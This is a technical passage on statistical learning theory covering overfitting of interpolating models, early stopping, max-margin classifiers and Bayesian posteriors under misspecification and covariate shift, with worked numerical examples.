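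With twice as many features as examples and b² = s² = 1, the excess error is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. Always predicting zero has an excess error of 1. Adding the unavoidable error of 1 to each gives totals of 2.5 and 2.

| Visible features per example | Excess error of the minimum-norm solution |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 1.1 | 10.1 |
| 2 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.01 |
| always predicting zero | 1 |

In the first row there are more examples than features, so the model cannot fit the data exactly, and gradient descent reaches the ordinary least-squares solution, which is close to the best-in-class predictor. Beyond γ = 1, adding features never brings the excess error below 1 if b² and s² stay fixed. The best ridge penalty reduces the excess error at γ = 2 to about 0.78, so a learner that tolerates some training error can learn something useful from these data.

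The result is better if the added features reveal part of what was unseen. The variance s² then falls as γ rises, and Hastie and colleagues show that error can be lowest beyond the point where the model fits everything. They also study labels that depend on a few hidden factors, where each visible feature is a noisy measurement of those factors. With many such features per example, the best ridge penalty in their calculations was zero, even though the labels were noisy. The measurement noise in the features itself acts as a ridge penalty, much as the weak features did above.

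### When the truth is not linear

In this calculation, the average label is still a linear function of the visible features despite the unseen ones. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (Shamir, 2022) drops that assumption. Its model has a fixed number of strong features, which can have almost any distribution and any relation to the label, and a much larger number of weak Gaussian features, which make it possible to fit the training set exactly. The proof requires the dimension to grow faster than the cube of the number of examples.

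If the weak features are independent of the strong ones, the earlier calculation still holds, and the minimum-norm interpolator behaves like least squares on the strong features. Shamir proves that this interpolator, which gradient descent finds, converges to the best linear predictor even if the true relationship is not linear.

This result fails if the size of the weak features depends on the strong ones. Correcting an error e on an example whose weak features have squared length g adds e²/g to the squared norm. The interpolator therefore minimises a weighted sum of squared errors, with less weight on examples with large weak features. The weights don't matter in the limit if the true function is linear, because it is then the best fit under any weighting, but otherwise different weightings have different best fits.

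In one of Shamir's examples, the single strong feature x is uniform between −c and c, and the label is exactly eˣ, with no noise. The weak features of each data point have squared length eˣ. For c = 1, the best linear predictor through the origin has slope 1.10. The minimum-norm interpolator's slope tends to zero, so on new inputs it is no better than always predicting zero.

The loss can cause a similar mismatch. Gradient descent from zero reaches the same minimum-norm solution for every loss that is zero only at the correct label, but the best predictor on new data depends on the loss. With independent weak features, the minimum-norm solution approaches a least-squares fit, which estimates the mean label. For the absolute loss, the best prediction is the median, which differs from the mean when the noise is skewed.

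The kind of overfitting can depend on how one measures the error, even for a single interpolator. Joshi, Vardi and Srebro (2023), in *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, analyse the fit with the smallest sum of squared weights among networks with one input and one hidden layer of unlimited width. For the squared loss, nobody has shown that gradient descent finds exactly this fit, although in earlier experiments networks trained by gradient descent had spikes similar to this fit's.

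The spikes arise because minimising this norm favours fits with few kinks, which is also why it selected the tent over the smooth spline. For the data points (0, 0), (0.01, 1), (0.11, 1) and (0.12, 0), the steep line through the first two meets the steep line through the last two at (0.06, 6). The least-norm fit follows both lines to that peak, although no label exceeds 1.

Joshi and colleagues prove that, for randomly placed inputs with noisy labels, the mean absolute error stays within a constant factor of the minimum with high probability, but the mean squared error goes to infinity. A rough calculation explains the difference. A tall spike needs a very close pair of inputs on each side of a gap, so the share of gaps with a spike taller than h falls like 1/h², which makes the average height finite but the average squared height infinite. When the inputs are evenly spaced, no pair is unusually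 close, and the overfitting is tempered for both measures.

### Noisy labels in classification

Running gradient descent to convergence causes a further problem in classification, because the weights never stop growing. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) analyses Gaussian inputs with labels that follow a logistic model. The label is positive with probability 1/(1 + exp(−x·w*)), where w* is the true weight vector, so even the best classifier errs on a fixed share of new cases. The inputs have at least as many dimensions as there are examples, which makes the training data separable despite the noise.

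As training continues, the scores of misclassified new examples tend to minus infinity, as in Soudry's result on validation sets. Wu and colleagues prove that the expected logistic loss on new data therefore goes to infinity.

The predicted probabilities tend to 0 or 1. If the true probability is 0.8, a prediction of 0 or 1 is off by at least 0.2. Wu and colleagues measure calibration error as the average squared difference between predicted and true probabilities, and prove that its limit is above a positive constant. Both results hold for every problem of this type, whatever the variances of the inputs.

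#### What early stopping achieves

Gradient descent passes through much better solutions on the way to a perfect fit. In a simulation with 1,000 examples and 2,000 dimensions, the logistic loss and the error rate on new data were both close to their minimum at a suitable stopping time, then rose as training approached a perfect fit.

The proof compares the current weights wₜ with a fixed vector u. For training loss L, step size η and a start at zero, Wu and colleagues use the inequality

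‖wₜ − u‖²/(2ηt) + L(wₜ) ≤ L(u) + ‖u‖²/(2ηt)

As long as the training loss is above L(u), this implies ‖wₜ − u‖ ≤ ‖u‖, so the weights are at most twice as long as u. If u is the true weight vector and training stops as soon as the loss falls below L(u), the learned weights fit the training data at least as well as u does and are not much longer. Standard bounds for short weight vectors then limit the loss on new data.

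With infinitely many dimensions, the true weights may have infinite length, so Wu and colleagues let u contain only the most important components and include more of them as the number of examples n grows. They conclude that early-stopped gradient descent is consistent for every problem of this type, meaning that its logistic loss, error rate and predicted probabilities all approach the best possible as n grows.

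The bound on the logistic loss also holds under misspecification, however the labels depend on the inputs, provided that the inputs have light tails. The vector w* is then the linear predictor with the lowest expected logistic loss, so early-stopped gradient descent meets the agnostic standard for this loss. The guarantees for probabilities and error rates don't carry over, because the predictor with the lowest logistic loss in a misspecified class need not have accurate probabilities or the lowest error rate.

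These theorems show that a good stopping time exists, but it depends on w*, which no learner knows. In practice, people choose a stopping time using a validation set, although the validation loss and validation error can be lowest at different times, as in Soudry's CIFAR-10 network.

Keeping only the direction of the weights avoids the infinite loss, but the error rate can still be high. Wu and colleagues consider problems in which only a few directions matter and the number of dimensions is of order n log n, where n is the number of training examples. With high probability, every classifier that fits the training labels, including one found by random guessing, then has an error rate that exceeds the minimum by at least a constant divided by √(log n). Halving this bound requires raising n to the fourth power, say from a thousand examples to a trillion. A classifier that fits the training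 labels needs exponentially many examples to reach a small excess error, whereas early stopping needs only polynomially many.

#### Early stopping and ridge regression

Early stopping has much the same effect as a ridge penalty. In linear regression, let s be an eigenvalue of XᵀX. Under gradient flow from zero on ½‖Xw − y‖², the component of w along the corresponding eigenvector reaches a fraction 1 − e^(−st) of its final value by time t. Ridge regression with penalty λ gives a fraction s/(s + λ) of the same value. With λ = 1/t, early stopping and ridge give 9.5% and 9.1% when st = 0.1, 63% and 50% when st = 1, and nearly 100% and 91% when st = 10. Both methods fit the directions with large s and keep the weights close to zero along those with small s, which would mostly fit noise.

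Wu and colleagues prove a looser version for any smooth convex loss, including the logistic loss. With λ = 1/(ηt), the angle between the gradient descent solution and the penalised one is at most 45 degrees, and the gradient descent solution is between 0.585 and 3.415 times as long. On separable data, both solutions grow without limit, but the distance between them shrinks to zero if the support vectors span the same space as all the inputs. Without that condition, the distance can go to infinity, as an example with two data points shows.

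A ridge penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior, so stopping early moves gradient descent towards the MAP estimate of a noise-model posterior.

### Where max-margin classifiers do well

Several earlier papers prove that max-margin classifiers can fit noisy labels and still reach nearly the lowest possible error rate. Wu and colleagues see no conflict with their own results, because each earlier result applies to particular kinds of data. One of the clearest explanations is Shamir's model, which has a few strong features and very many weak ones.

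The max-margin problem asks for the shortest weights that give every example a score of at least 1. Let v be the weights on the strong features. If they already give an example that score, the weak features have nothing to do. Otherwise they must make up the shortfall, at a cost equal to its square if the weak parts of the inputs have length one and are orthogonal. The max-margin classifier therefore chooses the v that minimises

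‖v‖² + Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ v·xᵢ)²

where xᵢ now contains only the strong features. As the number of examples grows, the first term becomes negligible. Shamir proves that v then minimises the expected squared hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y v·x)², on new data. Gradient descent on the logistic loss thus ends up minimising the expected value of a loss that the modeller never chose.

Benign overfitting therefore depends on whether the minimiser of the squared hinge loss classifies well. Suppose a linear classifier separates the true labels by a positive margin, and label noise flips each label with probability q. Shamir proves that, for nearly any bounded distribution of the strong features, the max-margin classifier recovers the true labels on new data if q is small enough. For some symmetric distributions, it does so for every q below ½.

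Much of the difference from Wu's lower bound on the error rate comes from the number of dimensions. Shamir assumes far more than n³, which leaves ample room to fit the noise, while the lower bound applies to problems with about n log n. But a good error rate doesn't make the predicted probabilities accurate. In Wu's setting, they tend to 0 or 1 no matter how many weak directions there are.

#### A wrong class of classifiers

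Shamir also proves that, for some distributions, minimising the squared hinge loss gives useless classifiers. For example, suppose every example has the label plus and one strong feature x, which is 1 in 90% of cases and −20 in the rest. The best linear classifier through the origin has a positive weight and misclassifies only the 10% of cases where x = −20. But the squared hinge loss penalises that error so heavily that its minimiser has a weight of about −0.027. With enough weak features, the max-margin classifier fits every training example but misclassifies 90% of new cases.

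A mismatch between the model and the true rule does less harm when the inputs are Gaussian. Aubin and colleagues, whose linear teacher was used in the earlier comparison with the posterior average, also considered a "rectangle door" teacher. It labels an input plus if the input's component along a hidden direction lies between two thresholds, and minus otherwise. No linear classifier can represent this rule. For thresholds at 0 and 1, the best linear classifier through the origin points along the hidden direction and misclassifies the 15.9% of inputs whose component exceeds 1.

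When there are twice as many dimensions as examples, the data are linearly separable even though the class of linear classifiers does not contain the true rule. The standard formula for the largest margin in high dimensions then implies that the max-margin classifier misclassifies about 48% of new cases. Its direction is almost unrelated to the hidden direction, because most of the label is effectively noise for a linear classifier and the inputs have no weak directions. With about 2.1 or more examples per dimension, no linear classifier fits the data, so the max-margin theorem no longer applies.

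### Data that no classifier in the class can fit

Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression*, describe where gradient descent goes for any data set, separable or not. As before, let zᵢ be an input multiplied by its label. An example belongs to the separable part of the data if some weight vector gives it a positive score and gives no other example a negative one.

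Let S be the space spanned by the examples outside the separable part. Ji and Telgarsky prove that the weights behave differently inside S and orthogonal to it:

- Inside S, the weights converge to a finite vector, the unique minimiser of the loss on the conflicting examples.
- Orthogonal to S, they grow like log t, and their direction converges to the max-margin direction for the separable part.

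The theorem covers gradient descent started at zero on the logistic and exponential losses. The component of the iterates inside S converges much faster than their direction, which converges at the same slow logarithmic rate as on separable data.

For example, suppose the input (0, 1) appears three times, twice labeled plus and once labeled minus, and the input (1, 0) appears once, labeled plus. The labels for (0, 1) conflict, so S is the second axis. The logistic loss on those three examples is lowest when the second weight is ln 2, which gives (0, 1) a probability of 2/3 of being plus, matching the observed frequency. No example of (1, 0) is labeled minus, so the first weight grows like log t and the probability that (1, 0) is plus tends to 1, even though that input appears only once.

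At an input that combines both directions, the growing weight eventually determines the label. The score of (−0.05, 1) is about ln 2 − 0.05 log t, so its label changes from plus to minus at around t = 1,000,000. After a long enough run, one uncontradicted example has more effect on this label than the three that contain information about the noise.

If every example conflicts with others, the data has no separable part. The logistic loss then has a single minimum within the span of the data, and gradient descent from zero converges to it with suitable step sizes. As the number of examples grows and the number of features stays fixed, this minimum approaches the linear predictor with the lowest expected logistic loss. For the rectangle-door teacher, that predictor points along the hidden direction, so gradient descent also approaches the lowest error rate of any linear classifier through the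 origin. Least squares regression behaves the same way, as in the first row of the table above. Deep networks have no comparable guarantee, because their loss can have many minima.

### Do current large models fit their training data exactly?

Nikolaou writes that people routinely train modern learners, such as deep networks, random forests and boosted classifiers, to a perfect fit. Pretraining does not bring large language models to a perfect fit, and Nikolaou's theorem on stored noise helps explain why. A model that fits every label has to store all the randomness in the labels, which for text is the uncertainty about each next token given the tokens before it.

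At the capacity Morris and colleagues estimated in 2025, the 8-billion-parameter model in their example could store only about 0.002 bits per training token. It could fit every token only if each one were about as predictable as whether an event with a 1-in-7,500 chance will happen. Ordinary text is far less predictable, so the model could not fit every token even if the capacity estimate were a hundred times too low.

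Pretraining at this scale therefore resembles the case of conflicting data more than the separable case. When a context continues in different ways, the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies. When a context occurs only once, or always continues in the same way, training pushes the probability of that continuation towards 1, as it did for the single example at (1, 0). This is only an analogy, since Ji and Telgarsky's theorem is about linear models.

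Fine-tuning on a small data set can be closer to interpolation. A set of 50,000 examples of 500 tokens each has 25 million tokens, so the same model has a capacity of more than 1,000 bits per token. Even if pretraining has used most of that capacity, enough may remain for an exact fit. Whether the model reaches one depends on how many passes the developer makes over the data and whether training stops early.

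## What a posterior predicts when no fitting solution is correct

The likelihood mostly determines how well a posterior predicts when training labels are wrong or the true function is outside the model class. If one training label is wrong, every solution in the zero-noise posterior reproduces it, so averaging them can't correct the prediction at that input. A posterior whose likelihood allows for label noise can put most of its weight on solutions that don't fit the wrong label.

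If nothing in the class fits the data, the zero-noise posterior is undefined, because there are no interpolating solutions to assign probability to. In regression, we can still take the limit of the posterior as the assumed noise shrinks to zero. For example, suppose we fit straight lines to the three points of the parabola y = x² at x = 0, ½ and 1. The posterior narrows to the least-squares line y = x − 1/12, and its variance goes to zero even though this line misses all three points.

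### Random networks that fit noisy labels

The argument that Guess and Check finds good networks assumed that the true function fits every training label, but it doesn't when some labels are wrong. Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*, prove what happens with noisy labels for deep networks whose inputs, weights and unit outputs are all 0 or 1. A "teacher" network of the same kind produces the true labels, and noise flips each one independently with probability q.

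For large training sets, a network drawn at random from those that fit the noisy labels has an expected error of about 2q(1 − q) on new noisy labels. With q = 0.1, this is 0.18, compared with 0.10 for the teacher. The smallest network that fits the labels (the one with the fewest weights for its depth) also has an error of about 0.18. Both therefore show tempered overfitting, and choosing the smallest network is no better than choosing at random.

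The formula implies that the random network disagrees with the teacher on a fraction q of new inputs, as if it had its own label noise. A new label also differs from the teacher's with probability q. The network's prediction is wrong when either the prediction or the new label, but not both, differs from the teacher's label, which happens with probability 2q(1 − q).

The theorem covers single posterior draws, not averages or votes. If different draws disagree with the teacher on different inputs, a vote could remove nearly all of these disagreements and bring the error down to 0.10. If they tend to disagree on the same inputs, a vote would help little or even increase the error. Since draws disagree with the teacher 10% of the time on average, half or more of them can be wrong together on at most 20% of inputs. A vote's error on noisy labels could therefore be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.1 +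 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.26.

Harel and colleagues also prove a weaker bound for flips that depend on the input. A counting argument similar to the one for clean labels explains where it comes from. A network can use some of its units to compute the teacher's function and others to memorise which of the n labels the noise flipped. Memorising the flips takes about nH(q) weights, where

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

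A random network has all of these weights right with probability about 2^(−nH(q)). Requiring the unused units to be off lowers this probability, but only slightly if there are few units compared with n. A network with error rate ε on new cases fits all n examples with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, so such networks make up a negligible share of those that fit if this is far below 2^(−nH(q)). The error of a random fitting network is therefore at most about 1 − 2^(−H(q)), or 0.28 for q = 0.1.

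These networks have at least 16 layers, and each layer must have somewhat more than n^(3/4) units. The weights can far outnumber the examples, but the number of units must be small compared with n, so the theorem is informative only for very large training sets. It also requires that training inputs rarely repeat, because no network can fit two copies of an input with opposite labels.

### Convergence to the closest member

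A noise-model posterior doesn't have to interpolate, and with enough data it can find the best member of a class that doesn't contain the truth. "Best" here refers to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a member p and the true distribution p₀ is

K(p) = E[log p₀(y | x) − log p(y | x)]

where the expectation is over new data. Only the second term depends on p, so the member with the smallest divergence also has the lowest expected log loss, −log p(y | x). With Gaussian noise of a fixed variance, that member is the best in its class for squared error too.

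Comparing two members, a and b, shows why the posterior moves towards this member. After n independent examples, their log posterior odds equal their log prior odds plus n times the difference between their average training losses. This difference approaches K(b) − K(a), so the odds in favour of the closer member grow exponentially.

In the earlier parabola example, the best line, y = x − 1/6, has an expected squared error 1/36 lower than that of y = x/2. If the likelihood assumes Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1, each example adds on average (1/36)/0.02, or about 1.4, to the log odds in favour of the better line. Ten examples typically make the odds about a million to one, although both lines are false.

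If several members are equally close to the truth, the posterior may never settle on one. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to a set that can contain more than one member, and that it need not converge within this set. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only two hypotheses are that heads has probability ¼ or ¾. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of ¾ by three, and each tail divides them by three. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, which makes the odds about 5 × 10⁴⁷ to one in favour of one hypothesis. As the tosses continue, the favoured hypothesis keeps changing. Weighting the two equally would give heads its true probability of ½, but the posterior weights are rarely close to equal.

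#### What convergence requires

Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, gives conditions for the posterior to converge to a single point even if the model is wrong. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, extend the theory to classes with infinitely many parameters and also work out the speed of convergence. Besides a technical condition on likelihood ratios, their basic theorem has these requirements:

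- The examples are independent draws from one distribution.
- The class has a closest member p*, at a finite divergence from the truth.
- The prior gives enough probability to members that are nearly as close as p*. For convergence to within a distance ε of p*, this probability must be at least about e^(−nε²), up to a constant in the exponent.
- The class is not too complex for the amount of data. Roughly, about e^(nε²) suitable sets must be enough to cover the members at any given distance beyond ε.

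The last condition is necessary because a very large class can contain so many poor members that some fit the sample well by luck. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give examples in which the prior puts positive probability on every Kullback–Leibler neighbourhood of p* but the posterior still fails to converge to it. They also show that, under this prior condition, the posterior rules out any one convex set of distributions whose divergences all exceed that of p* by some fixed amount. But the members far from p* usually don't form a convex set, so a proof has to cover them with many such sets.

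The conditions are easier to meet when the number of parameters is fixed. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, show that it's enough for the parameters to lie in a closed, bounded region with a unique closest member in its interior, if the likelihood is sufficiently smooth and the prior density is continuous and positive near that member. But when an overparameterised model grows with the data, its error can stay high however many examples there are, as the regression example below shows.

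#### Confidence in a wrong model

The posterior narrows as data accumulate, whether or not the class contains the truth. In the smooth models that Kleijn and van der Vaart study, it approaches a normal distribution whose width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

A narrow posterior is not evidence that the class contains the truth. At x = ½, the best line for the parabola predicts 1/3, but the true value is ¼. After 10,000 examples, with an assumed noise standard deviation of 0.1, the posterior standard deviation of the line's height at that point is about 0.001, so the true value is about 83 standard deviations away. The prediction for a new label is less misleading because it also includes the assumed noise.

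The posterior's width can be wrong even as a measure of uncertainty about the best member of the model. In an example from Kleijn and van der Vaart, the model assumes normal data with an unknown mean and variance 1, but the true variance is σ². The posterior mean converges to the true mean, but the posterior's width doesn't depend on σ. An interval with 95% posterior probability therefore contains the true mean in only about 67% of samples if σ = 2, and in more than 99.9% if σ = ½.

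#### Log loss and classification error

The member with the lowest log loss need not make the fewest classification errors. In the earlier example where every label is plus and the feature x is 1 in 90% of cases and −20 in the rest, a positive weight w misclassifies only 10% of cases. The expected logistic loss is

0.9 log(1 + e^(−w)) + 0.1 log(1 + e^(20w))

This is lowest at w ≈ −0.06, which misclassifies 90% of cases, as the minimiser of the squared hinge loss did. A posterior for logistic regression converges to this weight, and so does gradient descent on the logistic loss once both kinds of input have appeared in the training data. The poor result therefore comes from the choice of loss, not from Bayesian averaging.

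Even convergence to the lowest log loss can fail in an infinite class. *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, by Grünwald and Langford, gives a problem where the best classifier has an error of 20% but the Bayesian classifier's error can stay near 36% however much data it is trained on.

### How much noise to assume

The earlier regression example, in the setting of Hastie and colleagues, shows how much the assumed noise matters. It has twice as many features as examples, and the signal and effective noise both have variance 1. The minimum-norm interpolator's excess error over the best linear predictor was 1.5.

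Let p be the number of visible features, n the number of examples and γ = p/n. Give each weight an independent normal prior with variance 1/p, so that the expected squared norm of the weights is 1, the true value. If the likelihood assumes normal noise with variance τ, the posterior mean is the ridge solution

(XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀy, with λ = γτ

Let s be an eigenvalue of XᵀX/n. Ridge regression loses a fraction λ/(s + λ) of the signal along the corresponding direction. The squared loss of signal is λ²/(s + λ)², while the fitted noise contributes an amount proportional to s/(s + λ)². Averaging over all the eigenvalues gives

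excess error = λ²m₂ + γ(m − λm₂)

where m is the average of 1/(s + λ) and m₂ is the average of 1/(s + λ)². For large data sets, random matrix theory gives

m = [√((1 − γ + λ)² + 4γλ) − (1 − γ + λ)] / (2γλ)

and m₂ = −dm/dλ.

If the assumed noise is correct, τ = 1 and λ = 2. Then m = (√17 − 1)/8 ≈ 0.390 and m₂ ≈ 0.169, so the lost signal contributes 0.674 and the fitted noise 0.106, for a total of 0.78. If the assumed noise is 0.25, then λ = 0.5, m ≈ 1.281 and m₂ ≈ 2.213. The lost signal falls to 0.553 but the fitted noise rises to 0.349, for a total of 0.90. As τ goes to zero, the lost signal approaches 0.5 and the fitted noise approaches 1, which are the values for the minimum-norm interpolator.

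The last column of the table gives the posterior variance of the prediction at a typical new input, not counting label noise. It equals λm and would be the expected excess error if all the assumptions were correct.

| Assumed noise variance | Excess error of the posterior mean | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|
| tending to 0 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 1 (correct) | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
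| tending to infinity | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Assuming too little noise makes the predictions worse and the posterior overconfident. In the zero-noise limit, the actual excess error is three times the posterior variance. Assuming four times too much noise does less harm here than assuming four times too little, because overestimating the noise can at worst shrink the predictions to zero everywhere.

A single posterior draw does worse than the posterior mean, because its excess error is the sum of the two columns. That sum is about 1.56 with the correct noise variance and 2.0 in the zero-noise limit. Gradient descent from random starting weights with the prior's variance also has an excess error of 2.0, because each run ends at a draw from the zero-noise posterior.

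Collecting more data doesn't reduce the 0.78 if the number of features grows in proportion. With a million examples and two million features, the posterior is still far from the best linear predictor. If the number of features stays fixed, γ and the excess error both fall towards zero. We therefore learn little from the convergence theorems about a model that stays overparameterised, even when its likelihood is right.

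### When averaging does worse on shifted inputs

All these results assume that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs. If they don't, averaging over a posterior can do worse than using the single MAP estimate. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) studied this in neural networks whose posteriors were sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which is accurate but takes a great deal of computation.

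They started from an earlier result for the image classifier ResNet-20, trained on CIFAR-10. On ordinary test images, the Bayesian average was more than five percentage points more accurate than the MAP estimate. But on images at the strongest pixelation level, the Bayesian average was 44% accurate, against 69% for MAP.

The new experiments used smaller networks, trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 without data augmentation. For each posterior, Izmailov and colleagues ran one chain of 100 iterations and discarded the first ten. They compared the resulting averages with a MAP estimate and with an ensemble of ten separately trained MAP estimates. The Bayesian networks did well on ordinary test images and on rotated, shifted or stretched digits, but they were much less accurate under many other corruptions. On MNIST digits with added fog or changed brightness, a Bayesian convolutional network with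 a Laplace prior did no better than chance, while the ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy. When the convolutional networks trained on MNIST were tested on photographed house numbers, the Bayesian versions scored nearly 20 points lower than MAP.

#### Weights that the data never test

Some pixels near the edge of MNIST images are zero (black) in every training image. The first-layer weights attached to these pixels never affect a training prediction, so the likelihood doesn't depend on them. If the prior treats them as independent of the other weights, their posterior is the same as their prior. The MAP estimate sets them to zero, where a zero-mean Gaussian prior has its highest density. If noise brightens those pixels in a test image, the MAP network's output doesn't change, but every network drawn from the posterior multiplies the noise by random weights.

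In a linear model, the random weights average out to zero, so the posterior mean still matches the MAP estimate. A ReLU unit prevents this cancellation. Suppose a hidden unit receives an input of 1 from a digit, and then 25 edge pixels with standard normal weights turn fully white. The pixels add a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 5 to the input. The unit's output stays at 1 under MAP, but its average output under the posterior rises to about 2.5 because the ReLU replaces negative values with zero.

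The same problem arises whenever the training inputs satisfy an exact linear relationship, such as two pixels that always have the same brightness. Izmailov and colleagues prove that, with independent Gaussian priors of equal variance on the first layer's weights, the posterior has the same spread as the prior in the corresponding direction of weight space, and the MAP estimate is zero in that direction. For convolutional layers, the result applies when the linear relationship holds within the small image patches that the layer processes.

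They tested this explanation by adding noise to MNIST images along particular directions. Noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation in the training images affected the Bayesian average and MAP about equally. Noise along the 50 directions of least variation hurt the Bayesian average but hardly affected MAP.

This failure, unlike convergence to a wrong model, occurs even though the class contains a good solution, which MAP finds. The training data never narrow the posterior in some directions, because all values of the untested weights give the same log loss on the training distribution. The posterior therefore has no unique closest member to converge to.

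Gradient descent alone doesn't avoid the problem either. Izmailov and colleagues point out that the penalty from the prior pushes the untested weights to zero. Without a penalty, these weights receive no gradient and keep their starting values, which are random like those in a single posterior draw.

#### Changing the prior

One repair is to give the untested directions a narrow prior. Izmailov and colleagues propose a Gaussian prior for the first layer with covariance

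αΣ + εI

where Σ is the covariance of the training inputs, α sets the overall scale and ε is a small positive number. In a direction where the inputs never vary, the prior variance is only ε, so the posterior draws stay close to zero there too. Computing Σ requires the training inputs but not their labels.

This prior improved the fully connected network on MNIST and the convolutional network on CIFAR-10 under most kinds of shift, especially noise. Both became competitive with the ensembles, particularly on images from other data sets. The prior helped much less with the convolutional network on MNIST, for which the paper proposes another prior that limits the sum of the weights. MAP still did better on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast.

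A more recent method by Wenger and colleagues uses the prior only as the starting point for training, and they report strong results on both ordinary test data and shifted data. But a weight attached to a pixel that is always black in the training data gets no gradient, so it keeps its starting distribution. How well the method handles such pixels therefore depends on how wide that distribution is.

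### The four methods compared

The table is for new inputs drawn from the training distribution. The entries for gradient descent refer to linear models unless otherwise noted, and "best in class" means the predictor in the model class with the lowest expected value of the named loss.

| Situation | Converged gradient descent | Early-stopped gradient descent | Zero-noise posterior | Noise-model posterior |
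|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Truth in the class, noisy labels | Fits the noise; the harm ranges from negligible to severe, depending on the inputs | Close to the best possible in logistic regression with enough data and a well-chosen stopping time | Every member fits the noise; one draw has an error of about 2q(1 − q) in the binary networks of Harel and colleagues | Approaches the truth if the noise model is right and the class is simple enough for the amount of data |
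| (b) Truth outside the class, sample can be fitted | Can approach the best linear predictor or do worse than predicting zero | Close to best in class for logistic loss with enough data and a well-chosen stopping time | Every member is wrong; in standard regression, the mean equals the minimum-norm solution | Depends on the assumed noise; the excess error runs from 0.78 to 1.5 in the regression example as the assumed noise falls from its correct value to zero |
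| (c) No member fits the sample | Approaches best in class for the training loss if the number of features stays fixed; no comparable guarantee for deep networks | Approaches the same predictor if the stopping time grows suitably with the data | Undefined | Approaches best in class for log loss if the convergence conditions hold |
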